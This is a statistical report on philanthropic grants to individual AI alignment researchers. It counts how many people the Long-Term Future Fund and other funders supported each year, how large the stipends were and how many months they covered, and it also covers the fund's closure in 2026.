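# Grants to Individual Alignment Researchers: How Many, How Large and How Long

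## What counts as a grant to an individual alignment researcher?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to notice when they don't. It ranges from theoretical work on goals and agency to experiments on trained models. One large branch is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs internally. Most alignment researchers work for AI companies, nonprofit institutes or universities. A smaller group work alone or in pairs and live on grants from philanthropic funds.

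Some people work outside organisations because no employer has taken up their research agenda. Others have just left a mentored training programme with a half-finished project and no job, or want a few months to find out whether research suits them. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who ran a fund that paid many such people, thought a master's degree was less risky and less hard on people than independent research, because universities offer more social support. Linchuan Zhang also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported.

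Much of the other money for alignment research goes through institutions. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners have gathered £27 million for a programme that received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Individuals without an institution depend on a handful of funders, which differ widely in what they publish.

### The funders and their public records

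The Long-Term Future Fund, which made mostly small grants to people and early projects, left the most detailed record. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, its parent organisation. Its payout reports list grantees with the amount, the month and a short description of the grant's purpose, usually in the grantee's own words. EA Funds' *Grants Database* is a downloadable list of 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, but it also includes grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's sister funds for animal welfare, global health and community building.

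The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports leave out some grantees. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 13 people or groups, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. Another 25, who received $790,251, are listed without names. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues left 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, out of their report on the previous sixteen months. Anonymous entries still show a purpose and an amount, so they can be counted, but an outsider cannot tell whether two of them belong to the same person. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) explains that it could also refer applicants to private donors whose grants did not need a public report, so there may be no record of those grants.

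EA Funds has replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which supports individuals as well as organisations, typically with grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It plans to keep using the database and to publish quarterly reports, where private grants will appear only in the totals.

Manifund is an online platform that gives budgets to regrantors, people who then make grants at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 331 of these grants, which went to 201 projects and total $5.1 million, with the date, regrantor, project title and amount of each. It gives a duration only when the title includes one, and often doesn't name the recipient. A title like "General Career Support" ($38,000) leaves the planned work unclear. Manifund also runs *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from many funders, but it draws on public sources and so cannot supply details that the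 funders left out.

In each Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round, several evaluators assess applications, and software turns their judgements into recommended amounts. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund publishes a table for each round, and nearly all the grantees in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) are organisations or named programmes. Three are people: John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. In each case the formal recipient is a charity, and the stated purpose is general support of research "led by" that person. The table does not show how long the money should last or how much of it is pay.

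Lightspeed Grants was a 2023 programme with Tallinn as its largest funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the programme's $9.62 million of recommendations in a separate table, under labels such as "Nabeshima Interpretability Study" ($88,900). For most of the smaller grants, the columns for purpose and receiving charity read "TBD", so only the surname and topic in the label indicate who the grant was for and what it funded.

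Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, lets many funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. It accepts applications from individuals and has published a report on its first round. By default, only people with a role on the platform can see applications and evaluators' notes. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, lists many but not all of its grants on its website.

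### Kinds of grant

Grants to individuals pay for different things. The examples below all come from the payout report by Zhang and colleagues. The last column refers to a strict count and a broad count. The strict count covers individuals paid by a grant to do at least one month of their own alignment research. The broad count adds those who received only a skill-building grant, support for a degree, or research expenses.

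| Kind of grant | What it pays for | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend | Time and living costs during a stated period of research | David Udell, $80,000 for one year, including a compute budget | Strict |
| Programme extension | Continuing a project begun in a mentored programme | Aidan Ewart, $23,159 for four months after MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers | Strict |
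| Skill-building grant | Study or retraining | Philip Quirke, $61,000 for six months | Broad only |
| Degree support | Tuition, sometimes with living costs | Gabriel Mukobi, $40,680 towards a master's at Stanford | Broad only |
| Compute or travel money | Expenses, with no pay | Joshua Clymer, $1,500 to rent processors for an experiment | Broad only |
| Retroactive payment | Research already done | Drake Thomas, $14,880 for a study of how proxy measures fail under optimisation | Strict, if it covers a month or more |

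Study and research grants can be hard to tell apart. The deliverables for Quirke's study grant include a paper and a software tool. Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for six months to "upskill and work on" an interpretability project, with the goal of producing a conference paper. It is sensible to classify each grant by the main purpose in its description. This puts Quirke's grant in the broad count only and Chughtai's in the strict count, though another reader could classify some grants differently.

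Retroactive payments are a smaller problem, because the rows usually don't include how long the work took. Udell's grant of $80,000 over 12 months comes to $6,667 a month. At that rate, Thomas's $14,880 would cover a little over two months, which is long enough for the strict count.

### Borderline cases

Many grants to individuals pass through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for someone without charitable status. AI Safety Support Ltd. played a similar role for Jay Bailey. It received $50,000 for a six-month stipend, plus expenses, so that Bailey could work on an interpretability project. The organisation is formally the grantee, but the money paid for Bailey's research time, so Bailey belongs in the strict count.

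A founder's first salary looks similar in the records. Palisade Research received $98,000 for six months of Jeffrey Ladish's pay and the costs of setting up the organisation, which planned to hire two assistants and build demonstrations for policymakers. This grant falls outside both counts because Ladish was working for an organisation, although a very new one. Some grants to companies should still count. Prompt Human Inc. received $43,159 so that Quentin Feuillade-Montixi could continue six months of research on how language models behave. The description mentions no other staff or running costs, so it would be hard to justify leaving this grant out of the strict count merely because it went to a company.

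Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year of a PhD at the University of Waterloo, about two-thirds of it for tuition. Wyeth studies the behaviour of AI systems that can modify themselves, which is plainly alignment research. But Wyeth does this work as an enrolled student, so the grant belongs only in the broad count.

Projects with two people are easy to miscount. Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq each have a row, for $32,000 and $32,002, and both rows describe a four-month stipend "for two people", so taking each description literally would give four researchers instead of two. Another row, which is anonymous, lists a $53,400 grant for two researchers writing one paper. Both counts are of people, so each of these projects adds two.

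Both counts exclude researchers in AI governance, the rules and institutions around AI, even when their concerns are close to those of alignment researchers. For example, the counts leave out Morgan Simpson's six-month grant of $32,653 to write two white papers and a series of case studies on AI governance. Counts that included such grants would cover AI safety as a whole.

Maintainers of research software are the hardest case to classify. Bryce Meyer received $50,000 to improve open-source tools that other people use for interpretability research. The strict count excludes this grant because its description includes no research question of Meyer's own. The broad count includes it as a research expense, since researchers would otherwise have to build or pay for the tools. The strict count does include Sviatoslav Chalnev's $35,000 stipend, because it covered interpretability research as well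 as tools.

### Grants, people and person-years

The number of grants a fund reports may differ from the number of people it supported, and fifty people may have done far less than fifty years of work. A funded person-year is twelve months of full-time stipend, held by one person or shared among several.

An invented fund makes five grants in a year. Ana receives a six-month full-time stipend and then a six-month full-time renewal. Ben receives a twelve-month half-time stipend, Chloe a four-month full-time programme extension, and Dev $900 to present a paper at a conference. The strict count is three people and the broad count is four, because Dev receives only expenses. The grants fund 1.83 person-years: 1.0 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.33 for Chloe. The number of grants is almost three times the number of person-years.

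Renewals and part-time work are common in the real records too. Chughtai received a second grant, of $42,460, two months after the first. Before the programme extension, Ewart had received $7,929 for six months of part-time research. The description omits the weekly hours, so any estimate of person-years has to assume what fraction of full time this was. Thomas Kwa's six-month stipend of $75,000 dates from December 2023, but most of the work presumably took place in 2024, so counts by year of award and by year of work would put Kwa in different years.

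Combining records from several funders can also count the same person twice. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Jacques Thibodeau $27,108 in October 2023, and the Lightspeed table from the same year lists $88,000 for "Thibodeau Alignment Research". This is almost certainly the same person, but a match would be harder to confirm with a more common surname. Wentworth appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's records for 2021 and 2024 and in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's for 2025. Adding up annual counts would include Wentworth three times, so the total would exceed the number of people ever funded.

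### Money recommended and money paid

After evaluators recommend an amount, the grant must pass legal and practical checks before anyone receives the money, and some of it is never paid. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million, about 6 percent less. EA Funds describes the grants in its database as "recommended", so totals from that source may slightly overstate what was paid.

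The gap can be much wider on the day of an announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, but only $6.15 million of that had already gone out, as speculation grants (fast grants made ahead of the main round). Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which recipients could claim only by raising money elsewhere. Nearly all the rest was pending, and the fund warned that it might not complete some grants if the logistics were too difficult. None of the awards to Wentworth, Lorell and Payor depended on matching.

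Speculation grants also make the table easy to misread, because it lists them beside the recommended totals. Wentworth's row shows a recommendation of $258,000 and a speculation grant of $200,000. The fund deducts the earlier speculation grant from the recommended amount, so the intended total is $258,000, not $458,000. If the speculation grant is larger than the recommendation, the speculation grant is the total. Payor had a speculation grant of $210,000 and a recommendation of $202,000, so Payor's total is $210,000.

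Grantees may not use all the money a fund awards them. Mukobi finished the master's degree in March 2024 instead of June and did not need the whole $40,680, but the payout report still lists the full amount.

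## How many individuals did the Long-Term Future Fund support each year?

By the strict count, the Long-Term Future Fund paid 11 people to do their own alignment research in 2021, 52 in 2022 and 52 in 2023. The broad count, which adds students, people retraining and people who received only expenses, is 91 for 2022 and 95 for 2023. Including unpublished grants would raise these numbers, probably by 10% to 20%. The fund's itemised reports stop in spring 2024. From then until the fund closed in August 2026, the public totals give only upper limits on the number of people it supported.

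### Totals in the payout reports

For 2019 and 2020, the table shows only dollar totals. It shows acceptance rates only from late 2021. The acceptance rate is higher when it excludes desk-rejected applications, which the fund turned down without a full evaluation.

| Period | Grants | Dollars | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, including desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | | $923,150 | | |
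| 2020 | | $1.4 million | | |
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | | |
| To July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | | |
| August to December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | 54% | |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5,363,105 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

The 2019 figure comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). It covers only one round and is the amount recommended, not the amount paid. In its May 2021 report, the fund gave its spending for all of 2020 and predicted that it would spend $3–8 million in 2021. Its three reports from 2021 add up to 79 grants and $4.71 million.

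Grants per month rose from about six in 2021 to about 20 in the next period (327 grants in 16 months), then fell to about 13 (141 grants in 11 months). The acceptance rate roughly halved between the last two periods. In the most recent period, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 159 of 672 excluding desk rejections. It paid out 141 grants, so some accepted applications had not led to a payment by the time of the report.

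Most of the reports contain figures that don't agree with each other:

- **December 2021.** Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, give a total of $2,123,577 at the top of the page and $2,081,577 in the text. The table uses the figure from the text.
- **January 2022 to April 2023.** The page header of the report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, has $12.6 million, but the text has $12.16 million. A grant to Solomon Sia for work on prediction markets is $71,000 in the write-up and $138,000 in the list, and an event for contest winners is $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in the other. The list has 261 rows. Adding the 52 grantees who asked to be left out gives 313, which is 14 short of 327. At least one of the missing grants appears in the text: a $31,500 supplement to Alexander Turner's research fellowship in 2022, which has no row.
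- **May 2023 to March 2024.** Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list 129 grants and left out 13 grantees, which makes 142 instead of 141. The extra one may be Logan Smith, who has a $40,000 grant among the highlights and another $40,000 grant in the main list. Eleven of the listed grants date from April 2024, after the reporting period ended. The listed and unlisted grants together come to $5.52 million, about 3 percent more than the stated total.

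None of these discrepancies is large enough to change the overall picture. The most puzzling is in the number of applications. Bergal and colleagues reported an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the sixteen months. But 327 grants at an acceptance rate of 37.4 percent implies only about 870 decisions. Withdrawn and undecided applications could account for the difference, and if so, an applicant's chance of getting a grant was lower than the published rate.

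### May 2023 to April 2024, row by row

Sorting the rows takes a few rules beyond the definitions of the two counts:

- The description has to mention alignment, technical AI safety or a recognisable branch of it such as interpretability. Like governance, the subjects of forecasting, biosecurity, outreach and community-building fall outside both counts, and so do descriptions too vague to place, such as "Project support".
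- If a grant combines study and research, it belongs in the strict count when the description puts research first or names a specific research project. Otherwise it belongs in the broad count only.
- If a research grant has no stated duration, it belongs in the strict count when it is at least $6,667, the monthly rate of David Udell's stipend. Smaller ones go in the broad count.
- An unpaid placement at a laboratory or university belongs in the strict count if the grant covered the person's living costs and the description doesn't say that the work was for a degree.
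- A person with several grants counts once, and each anonymous row counts as a new grantee.

Applied to all 129 rows, these rules give the following result.

| | Rows | People | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 55 | 51 | $2,083,751 |
| Broad count only | 24 | 25 | $1,017,774 |
| Outside both | 50 | | $1,887,967 |
| Total | 129 | | $4,989,492 |

The next table shows who is in each group, by date of first award in the list, so readers can move anyone they would classify differently.

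| First award | Strict count | Broad count only |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Brown, Ng, Lermen, Griffin, Bushnaq, Leventov, Bailey, Corlouer | Infanger, Karpov, Narayan, Prasad, Vercesi, Bussmann, anonymous ($63,242) |
| July–September 2023 | Tekofsky, Rehnberg, Chalnev, Wu, Chughtai, Goel, Nordby, anonymous ($4,309), anonymous ($48,451) | Batra, Meyer, Monson, Lugoj, Mukobi, anonymous ($115,000) |
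| October–December 2023 | Smith, Kwa, Pochinkov, Thomas, Furman, Dombrowski, Thibodeau, Cunningham, Gietz, Ewart, Feuillade-Montixi, Udell, anonymous pair ($53,400), anonymous ($48,423) | Dellago, Wyeth, Viteri, Binder, anonymous ($48,000) |
| January–March 2024 | Wentworth, Mathwin, Li, Williams, Fluri, Panickssery, Erlebach, Tzfati, Baker, Lamerton, Syntax, anonymous ($7,400) | Quirke, Wynroe, Bowen, anonymous ($275,000) |
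| April 2024 | Balcells, Dounia, van der Weij, Kwon, Sheshadri, Ensign, Soletskyi | |
| No date given | | Clymer, Thiergart, MacDiarmid |

Five people have two rows each in the strict count: Smith, Chughtai, Kwa, Ewart and Chalnev.

About seven of the 51 could reasonably be excluded from the count. Shoshannah Tekofsky's $90,000 paid for experiments on human collective intelligence that were meant to speed up alignment research but did not study AI systems. Harrison Gietz's grant was for "technical and/or governance research". Guillaume Corlouer's $6,800 for a project on how language models carry out searches is $133 above the one-month threshold. Roman Leventov's stipend was partly for professional development, and Lukas Fluri, Zachary Furman and one anonymous grantee worked inside other people's research groups.

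About seven people could also be added to the strict count. Keith Wynroe, for example, received money to continue "upskilling" after MATS and to carry on with open projects, and Benjamin Sturgeon's grant covered both independent research and community-building in South Africa. The plausible range for the strict count is therefore 44 to 58.

Including the April 2024 awards changes the annual rate slightly. Without them, the list covers eleven months and contains 44 people in the strict count and 69 in the broad count, or about 48 and 75 a year. With them, it covers twelve months and contains 51 and 76 people, though these counts will be a little low if the list was published before all of April's awards were in it.

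### January 2022 to April 2023

Under the same rules, the earlier list of 261 rows has 72 people in the strict count and 130 in the broad count. The list covers sixteen months, so these counts are equivalent to 54 and 98 people a year. The strict group received $3.57 million, or 29 percent of what the fund paid out in that period.

The descriptions in this list are shorter, often a single phrase, so more cases are doubtful. "Research on AI safety" ($30,103, Marius Hobbhahn) is in the strict count, although the description doesn't specify the kind of research or how long it lasted. "Investigate AI alignment options" ($54,250, Daniel O'Connell) could describe a research project or a career search, so it is only in the broad count. Shavindra Jayasekera's $38,101 for "research in machine learning and computational statistics" is in neither count because the description doesn't mention safety.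 Eleven inclusions in the strict count and nine exclusions from it are debatable, so that count could range from 61 to 81.

Team grants are also hard to count. Turner's team received $115,411 in March 2023 for a project on steering a model by changing its internal activity. Bergal and colleagues mention in the write-up that the money paid five people, but the row lists only Turner. The count includes only Turner because some of the others may have had grants of their own.

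Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 grant covered half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, paid the other half. Kosoy is in the strict count despite MIRI's contribution because the grant paid for Kosoy's own research agenda.

### The 2021 reports and the yearly series

The July 2021 report is the tidiest of the set: its 18 rows add up exactly to the stated $982,469. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *July 2021*, describe four grants that meet the strict definition:

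- Nick Hay, $150,000, to build simulated environments in which AI systems have to learn a group's culture. Hay was a visiting scholar at a Berkeley research centre.
- Alex Flint, $80,000, for independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency.
- Joe Collman, $35,000, for work on supervising AI systems with the help of other AI systems.
- James Bernardi, $28,320, for eight months of technical research with an Oxford doctoral student.

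These come to $293,320, or 30 percent of the total. Four more people, all working towards degrees, bring the broad count to eight. The other ten grants went to projects such as a forecasting tournament, a new governance institute and a book on the history of longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a priority.

The other two 2021 reports are short enough to sort in the same way. Together, the three reports include 11 people by the strict count and 21 by the broad count. John Wentworth and Adam Shimi each received two grants but are counted once. One of Wentworth's grants came from a private donor on the fund's recommendation.

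Sorting the later lists by the date of each award, instead of by report, produces a yearly series.

| Date of award | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to December 2021 | 11 | 21 |
| 2022 | 52 | 91 |
| 2023 | 52 | 95 |
| January to April 2024 | 21 | 25 |

The 2023 row includes the three people whose grants have no date. The strict column adds up to 136 but includes only 118 different people, because some had grants in more than one year. Of the 51 people in the most recent list, 14 had already received a research grant between January 2022 and April 2023. Renewals were therefore common, but most people funded in any one period were new.

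Between the last two reports, the fund's grants per month fell by 37 percent, while the strict count of individual alignment researchers fell only from 4.5 to a little over 4 per month. Their share of the listed grants rose from 27 to 43 percent, and their share of the money rose from 29 to 39 percent.

One likely reason is the growth of MATS, to which the fund gave $316,000 in June 2022. MATS appears in 7 of the 71 strict rows in the earlier list and 15 of the 55 in the later one. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the MATS grant for the report, noted that the programme offered fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship would. Many of its participants later applied for independent funding instead.

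### Unpublished and anonymous grants

If the grants that the fund left out of its lists were similar to the published ones, they would add about five people to the strict count for the most recent list and about 14 to the count for the earlier one. The most recent list has 51 strict-count people in 129 rows and omits 13 grantees, while the earlier list has 72 in 261 rows and omits 52.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
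|---|---|---|
| Strict count from published rows | 72 | 51 |
| With unpublished grants, same mix | 86 | 56 |
| If every unpublished grantee was an alignment researcher | 124 | 64 |
| Same mix, per year | 65 | 56 |

The last assumption in the table is extreme, since most published grants went to other things. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished grants had the same mix as the published ones. People working on policy or biosecurity may have had more reason to stay out of a public report than people studying neural networks, in which case the adjustment is too large. However, Zhang and colleagues suspected that some grantees asked for privacy because having a public funder can be annoying, which could apply to grantees in any field.

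Unpublished grants can also be large. The grants listed in the December 2021 report add up to $1,775,102, but the report's stated total is $2,081,577. Only two grantees had asked to be left out, so their grants would account for the difference of about $306,000, or more than $400,000 if the total excludes the two grants that private donors paid for.

Anonymous recipients make up six of the 51 people in the most recent list and 13 of the 72 in the earlier one. Some of them may also appear under their own names, so the true numbers could be slightly lower.

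Zhang and colleagues put the total for the 25 anonymous grants at $790,251, but the rows add up to $1,008,613. One row, $275,000 for an interpretability research platform, is larger than the difference, so a single late addition or change could explain the discrepancy.

### Growth in 2022 and the shortage of 2023

The jump from 11 people to 52 followed a change in how the fund raised money. Until 2021 it had relied heavily on small donors. In the second half of that year it applied to large institutional funders so that it could pay for every project it considered good enough, and it received two large grants at the end of the year. Bergal and colleagues expected the fund to depend mainly on large funders from then on. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022.

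Applications also nearly doubled, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, after the fund replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications in mid-2021. The fund still accepted half of the applications it evaluated in full, so it had enough money to expand along with demand.

This changed at the end of 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose leaders had been major donors to longtermist projects, collapsed in November, which left the whole field with less money. The fund raised its bar for grants, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants made earlier in 2022.

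By the following summer the fund was close to running out of money. It spent about $1 million a month from March through May 2023 and had $992,870.53 left on July 3. It wanted to raise at least $10 million for the next year. Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, as part of a plan to make the two funders more independent of each other. Meanwhile, the fund paused the weakest 40 percent of the grants that had met its funding standard.

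In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one person who had applied at the end of April wrote that two emails over four months had gone unanswered. The applicant received an apology for the delay and the missed emails. For someone with no salary, a wait that long could matter as much as the final decision, and the acceptance rate does not measure it.

The bar rose several more times and peaked around September 2023. The published list has eight awards totaling $164,890 for that month and 19 totaling $513,616 for October. Donors then used up the full matching offer, and by the spring of 2024 the bar had fallen to about its early 2023 level.

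The shortage is barely visible in the yearly strict count, for two reasons. The first four months of 2023, before the reserves ran low, were busy, with 23 people in the strict count. And when money was short, the fund cut back less on stipends for alignment researchers than on its other grants, either intentionally or because of who was applying.

### After March 2024

EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants in its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million. The five reports from 2021 onwards cover 547 grants and $22.24 million, which leaves about 273 grants and $12.8 million for all the other years. Subtracting the known spending from April 2019 and 2020 leaves about $10.4 million, an approximate upper limit on later spending.

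All of that would have to cover the 29 months from April 2024 to August 2026, plus 2017, 2018 and the rest of 2019. Even if the fund had spent nothing in those early years, it could have spent at most about $4.3 million a year after March 2024, on about 113 grants a year. In the last reported period, it spent at a rate of $5.85 million a year. If the mix of grants stayed the same, with 51 strict-count people for every 141 grants, the fund supported at most about 40 people a year after March 2024.

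If the lifetime total excludes unpublished grants, the same subtraction leaves up to $12.4 million, or $5.1 million a year. That is close to the $5.3 million a year that the fund spent on published grants in the last reported period, so spending may hardly have fallen. The fund would then have supported at most about 50 people a year. The real number is below the maximum in both cases, because the fund did make grants in its early years.

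The mix of grantees may also have changed. By early 2024, the fund had decided to apply a stricter standard to mechanistic interpretability proposals because other funders and employers had become interested in the field. Many of the people in the strict count worked in that field.

Replacing these limits with a proper count would require the grant records in the EA Funds grants database, which runs to 2025, or in Manifund's Trace, which last imported the EA Funds records on August 25, 2026. Someone would have to pick out this fund's grants from either source and classify them by hand.

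### Closure in August 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund closed because its managers wanted to leave. The fund's head gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, which hardly existed when the fund began in 2017. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. And full-time grantmaking left little time for direct experience of research and organisations, which the head thought was necessary for good grant decisions.

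Another reason was that grants to individuals were among those that created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. Grants to companies and for work close to policy had similar problems. All these grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and the head had begun to limit what the fund would consider. The head thought the charity's position was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it. Part of the difficulty of funding individuals was therefore administrative, and more donations would not have removed that part.

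The head of EA Funds argued against giving the Long-Term Future Fund's name to a new team, because the fund's reputation came from the judgement of particular people and their successors should earn their own. The charity is trying to make grants to individuals easier to process under the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The fund had about $3.7 million left, which would have lasted less than eight months at the 2023–24 rate of spending. The managers set aside three-quarters, or $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and kept the final say over its allocation. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant, which EA Funds rounds up to $1 million.

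## How large were the stipends, and how many months did they cover?

In the Long-Term Future Fund's last itemised list of grants, the typical full-time research stipend was $40,000 for six months, or $6,667 a month. Stipends for people continuing a MATS project were usually smaller and shorter but paid almost the same per month. The typical monthly rate was higher than in earlier lists, mainly because the fund made fewer very small awards. That rate comes to $80,000 a year, a little more than twice a standard US PhD stipend.

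### Amounts and monthly rates in 2023–24

The payout report by Zhang and colleagues has 55 rows in the strict count, and 43 of them give a length. Of those 43, three are for part-time work and 12 are for full-time work connected with MATS, which leaves 28 research stipends. These 28 are counted as full-time only because their descriptions don't mention part-time work. The 12 rows without a length, such as Jacques Thibodeau's $27,108, are left out because they give no monthly rate.

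The monthly rate is the amount divided by the number of months:

| Grantee | Amount | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Ng (programme extension) | $32,650 | 6 | $5,442 |
| Samuel Brown | $82,298 | 12 | $6,858 |
| Thomas Kwa | $75,000 | 6 | $12,500 |
| Egg Syntax | $55,000 | 4 | $13,750 |
| Sienka Dounia | $8,500 | 3 | $2,833 |

The next table does the same for every row with a grant length, and adds the skill-building grants from the broad count. The quartiles are the medians of the lower and upper halves of each group.

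| Kind of grant | Grants | Lower quartile | Median amount | Upper quartile | Median per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend | 28 | $28,563 | $40,000 | $52,500 | $6,667 |
| Programme extension | 12 | $20,330 | $29,392 | $41,276 | $6,724 |
| Skill-building grant | 12 | $7,754 | $20,798 | $54,500 | $4,764 |

Half of the research stipends paid between $5,943 and $8,007 a month. Five of the 28 paid $6,667 a month, either as $40,000 for six months or $80,000 for a year, so removing a few doubtful rows hardly changes the median.

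Six rows are doubtful because the money may not all have been one person's pay:

- Simon Lermen's $13,000 and David Udell's $80,000 include compute.
- Jay Bailey's $50,000 includes unspecified expenses.
- Shoshannah Tekofsky's $90,000 had to cover three experiments as well as six months of work.
- The rows for Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq count as one person each, at $8,000 a month. If each row really paid two people, the rate would be $4,000.

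Without these six rows, the median is still $40,000 in total and $6,667 a month. Removing compute costs can have a larger effect on a single person's rate. Yuxiao Li's grant, which has no stated length, is one of the few that list the stipend ($35,000) and compute ($10,000, or 22 percent of the total) separately. If Udell spent the same share on compute, Udell's pay was about $5,200 a month instead of $6,667.

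Four stipends paid less than $3,000 a month, and probably not all of them were meant to cover full living costs. An anonymous grantee received $4,309 for a four-month placement at MIT. Cindy Wu received $5,004 for four months, on condition that at least one month went to unpaid projects. Roman Leventov received $6,669 for six months. Dounia's grant was to support a move from Chad to London. These people may have had savings or other income that the descriptions don't mention. Excluding all four raises the median only to $6,762.

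At the other end, John Wentworth received $16,667 a month, ten times what some of these people did.

### How many months the grants covered

Six months was the most common length, both for research and for study. Programme extensions were more likely to last four.

| Kind of grant | 1–3 months | 4–5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend | 3 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| Programme extension | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
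| Skill-building grant | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

All seven research stipends in the second column covered four months. Of the three shorter stipends, two covered three months and the other funded a one-month literature review by Alfie Lamerton. Only Brown, Udell, Wentworth and Nicky Pochinkov received a full year of full-time support.

One reason for short grants was doubt about how well people work alone. Adam Gleave, who evaluated several grants for the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2021, held long-term independent research to a fairly high standard because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Gleave made an exception for Adam Shimi's one-year grant, partly because Shimi had research experience from a PhD and had a mentor who spent about an hour a week on the project. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation but was finding it hard to get one during the pandemic.

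The 40 full-time grants for research and programme extensions cost $1,669,550 and covered 220 months, or 18.3 person-years. The average was about $91,000 per person-year, more than the $80,000 implied by the median monthly rate, because Wentworth's large stipend also lasted a full year. Without it, the average was about $84,800. The $91,000 figure is better for estimating a budget, while the median better describes what a typical grantee received.

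### Part-time work and study

The three part-time stipends were $40,000 over a year for Ross Nordby, $7,929 over six months for Aidan Ewart, and $7,400 over four months for an anonymous MATS participant. The grant descriptions don't give weekly hours, but the rates allow a rough guess. If full-time work paid $6,667 a month, Nordby's stipend would cover half-time work. Ewart later received a full-time programme extension at $5,790 a month. At that rate, his part-time stipend would cover a little under a quarter of full-time work, or about nine hours a week.

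This method doesn't always work. Magdalena Wache's part-time stipend in 2022 was $62,040 for nine months, or $6,893 a month, which is more than most full-time researchers received at the time. Wache may have worked close to full time or had a higher rate.

Skill-building grants varied the most. Abhijit Narayan received $1,000 for four months of study and Artem Karpov $1,739 for six, which could have paid for little more than course materials or a few free hours. Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 for six months to move into alignment research, and Philip Quirke $61,000 for the same period. Their monthly rates, $11,667 and $10,167, were higher than those of 24 of the 28 people with research stipends. Someone who gives up an established career to retrain may need more money than a recent graduate who is already doing research.

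### Why the usual averages mislead

The fund paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants, a mean of $38,036. This is close to the median research stipend only by coincidence, because the list also includes grants of other kinds, such as $500 for a student's laptop, $140,000 for a coordinator of rationality meetups and $272,800 for the salaries and running costs of Apart Research, an organisation that runs research sprints. The largest grants also raise the mean considerably, from $33,664 without the top three to $38,678 across all 129 listed rows.

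The mean of $38,036 also doesn't show how many months a grant covered. At the median rate, it would pay for nearly six months of research, but a reader could easily mistake it for a year's income.

People also often quote a median of $25,000 for the fund's AI safety grants. A median is less sensitive to a few big awards, but this one covers several years and every kind of grant, including those for travel, equipment and course fees. Small grants of that sort were especially common in 2022 and early 2023, when about half the entries in the fund's list were for $20,000 or less.

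Narrowing the 2023–24 list to research stipends raises the median:

| Rows included | Number | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All listed grants | 129 | $30,000 |
| Strict and broad counts together | 79 | $35,000 |
| Full-time research stipends with a stated length | 28 | $40,000 |

A typical research stipend was more than $25,000, and a stipend for a year of full-time work was much more. The smallest of the four full-year research stipends was Pochinkov's, at $71,695.

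### Changes since 2021

For the period from January 2022 to April 2023, the same rules give 35 research stipends with stated lengths, and they give six from the fund's 2021 reports. For grants that paid two people, the rate is per person. US consumer prices were about 12 percent higher in 2023 than in 2021, and about 4 percent higher than in 2022.

| Period | Stipends | Median per month | In 2023 dollars |
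|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to December 2021 | 6 | $4,854 | $5,460 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 35 | $5,000 | $5,210 |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 28 | $6,667 | $6,667 |

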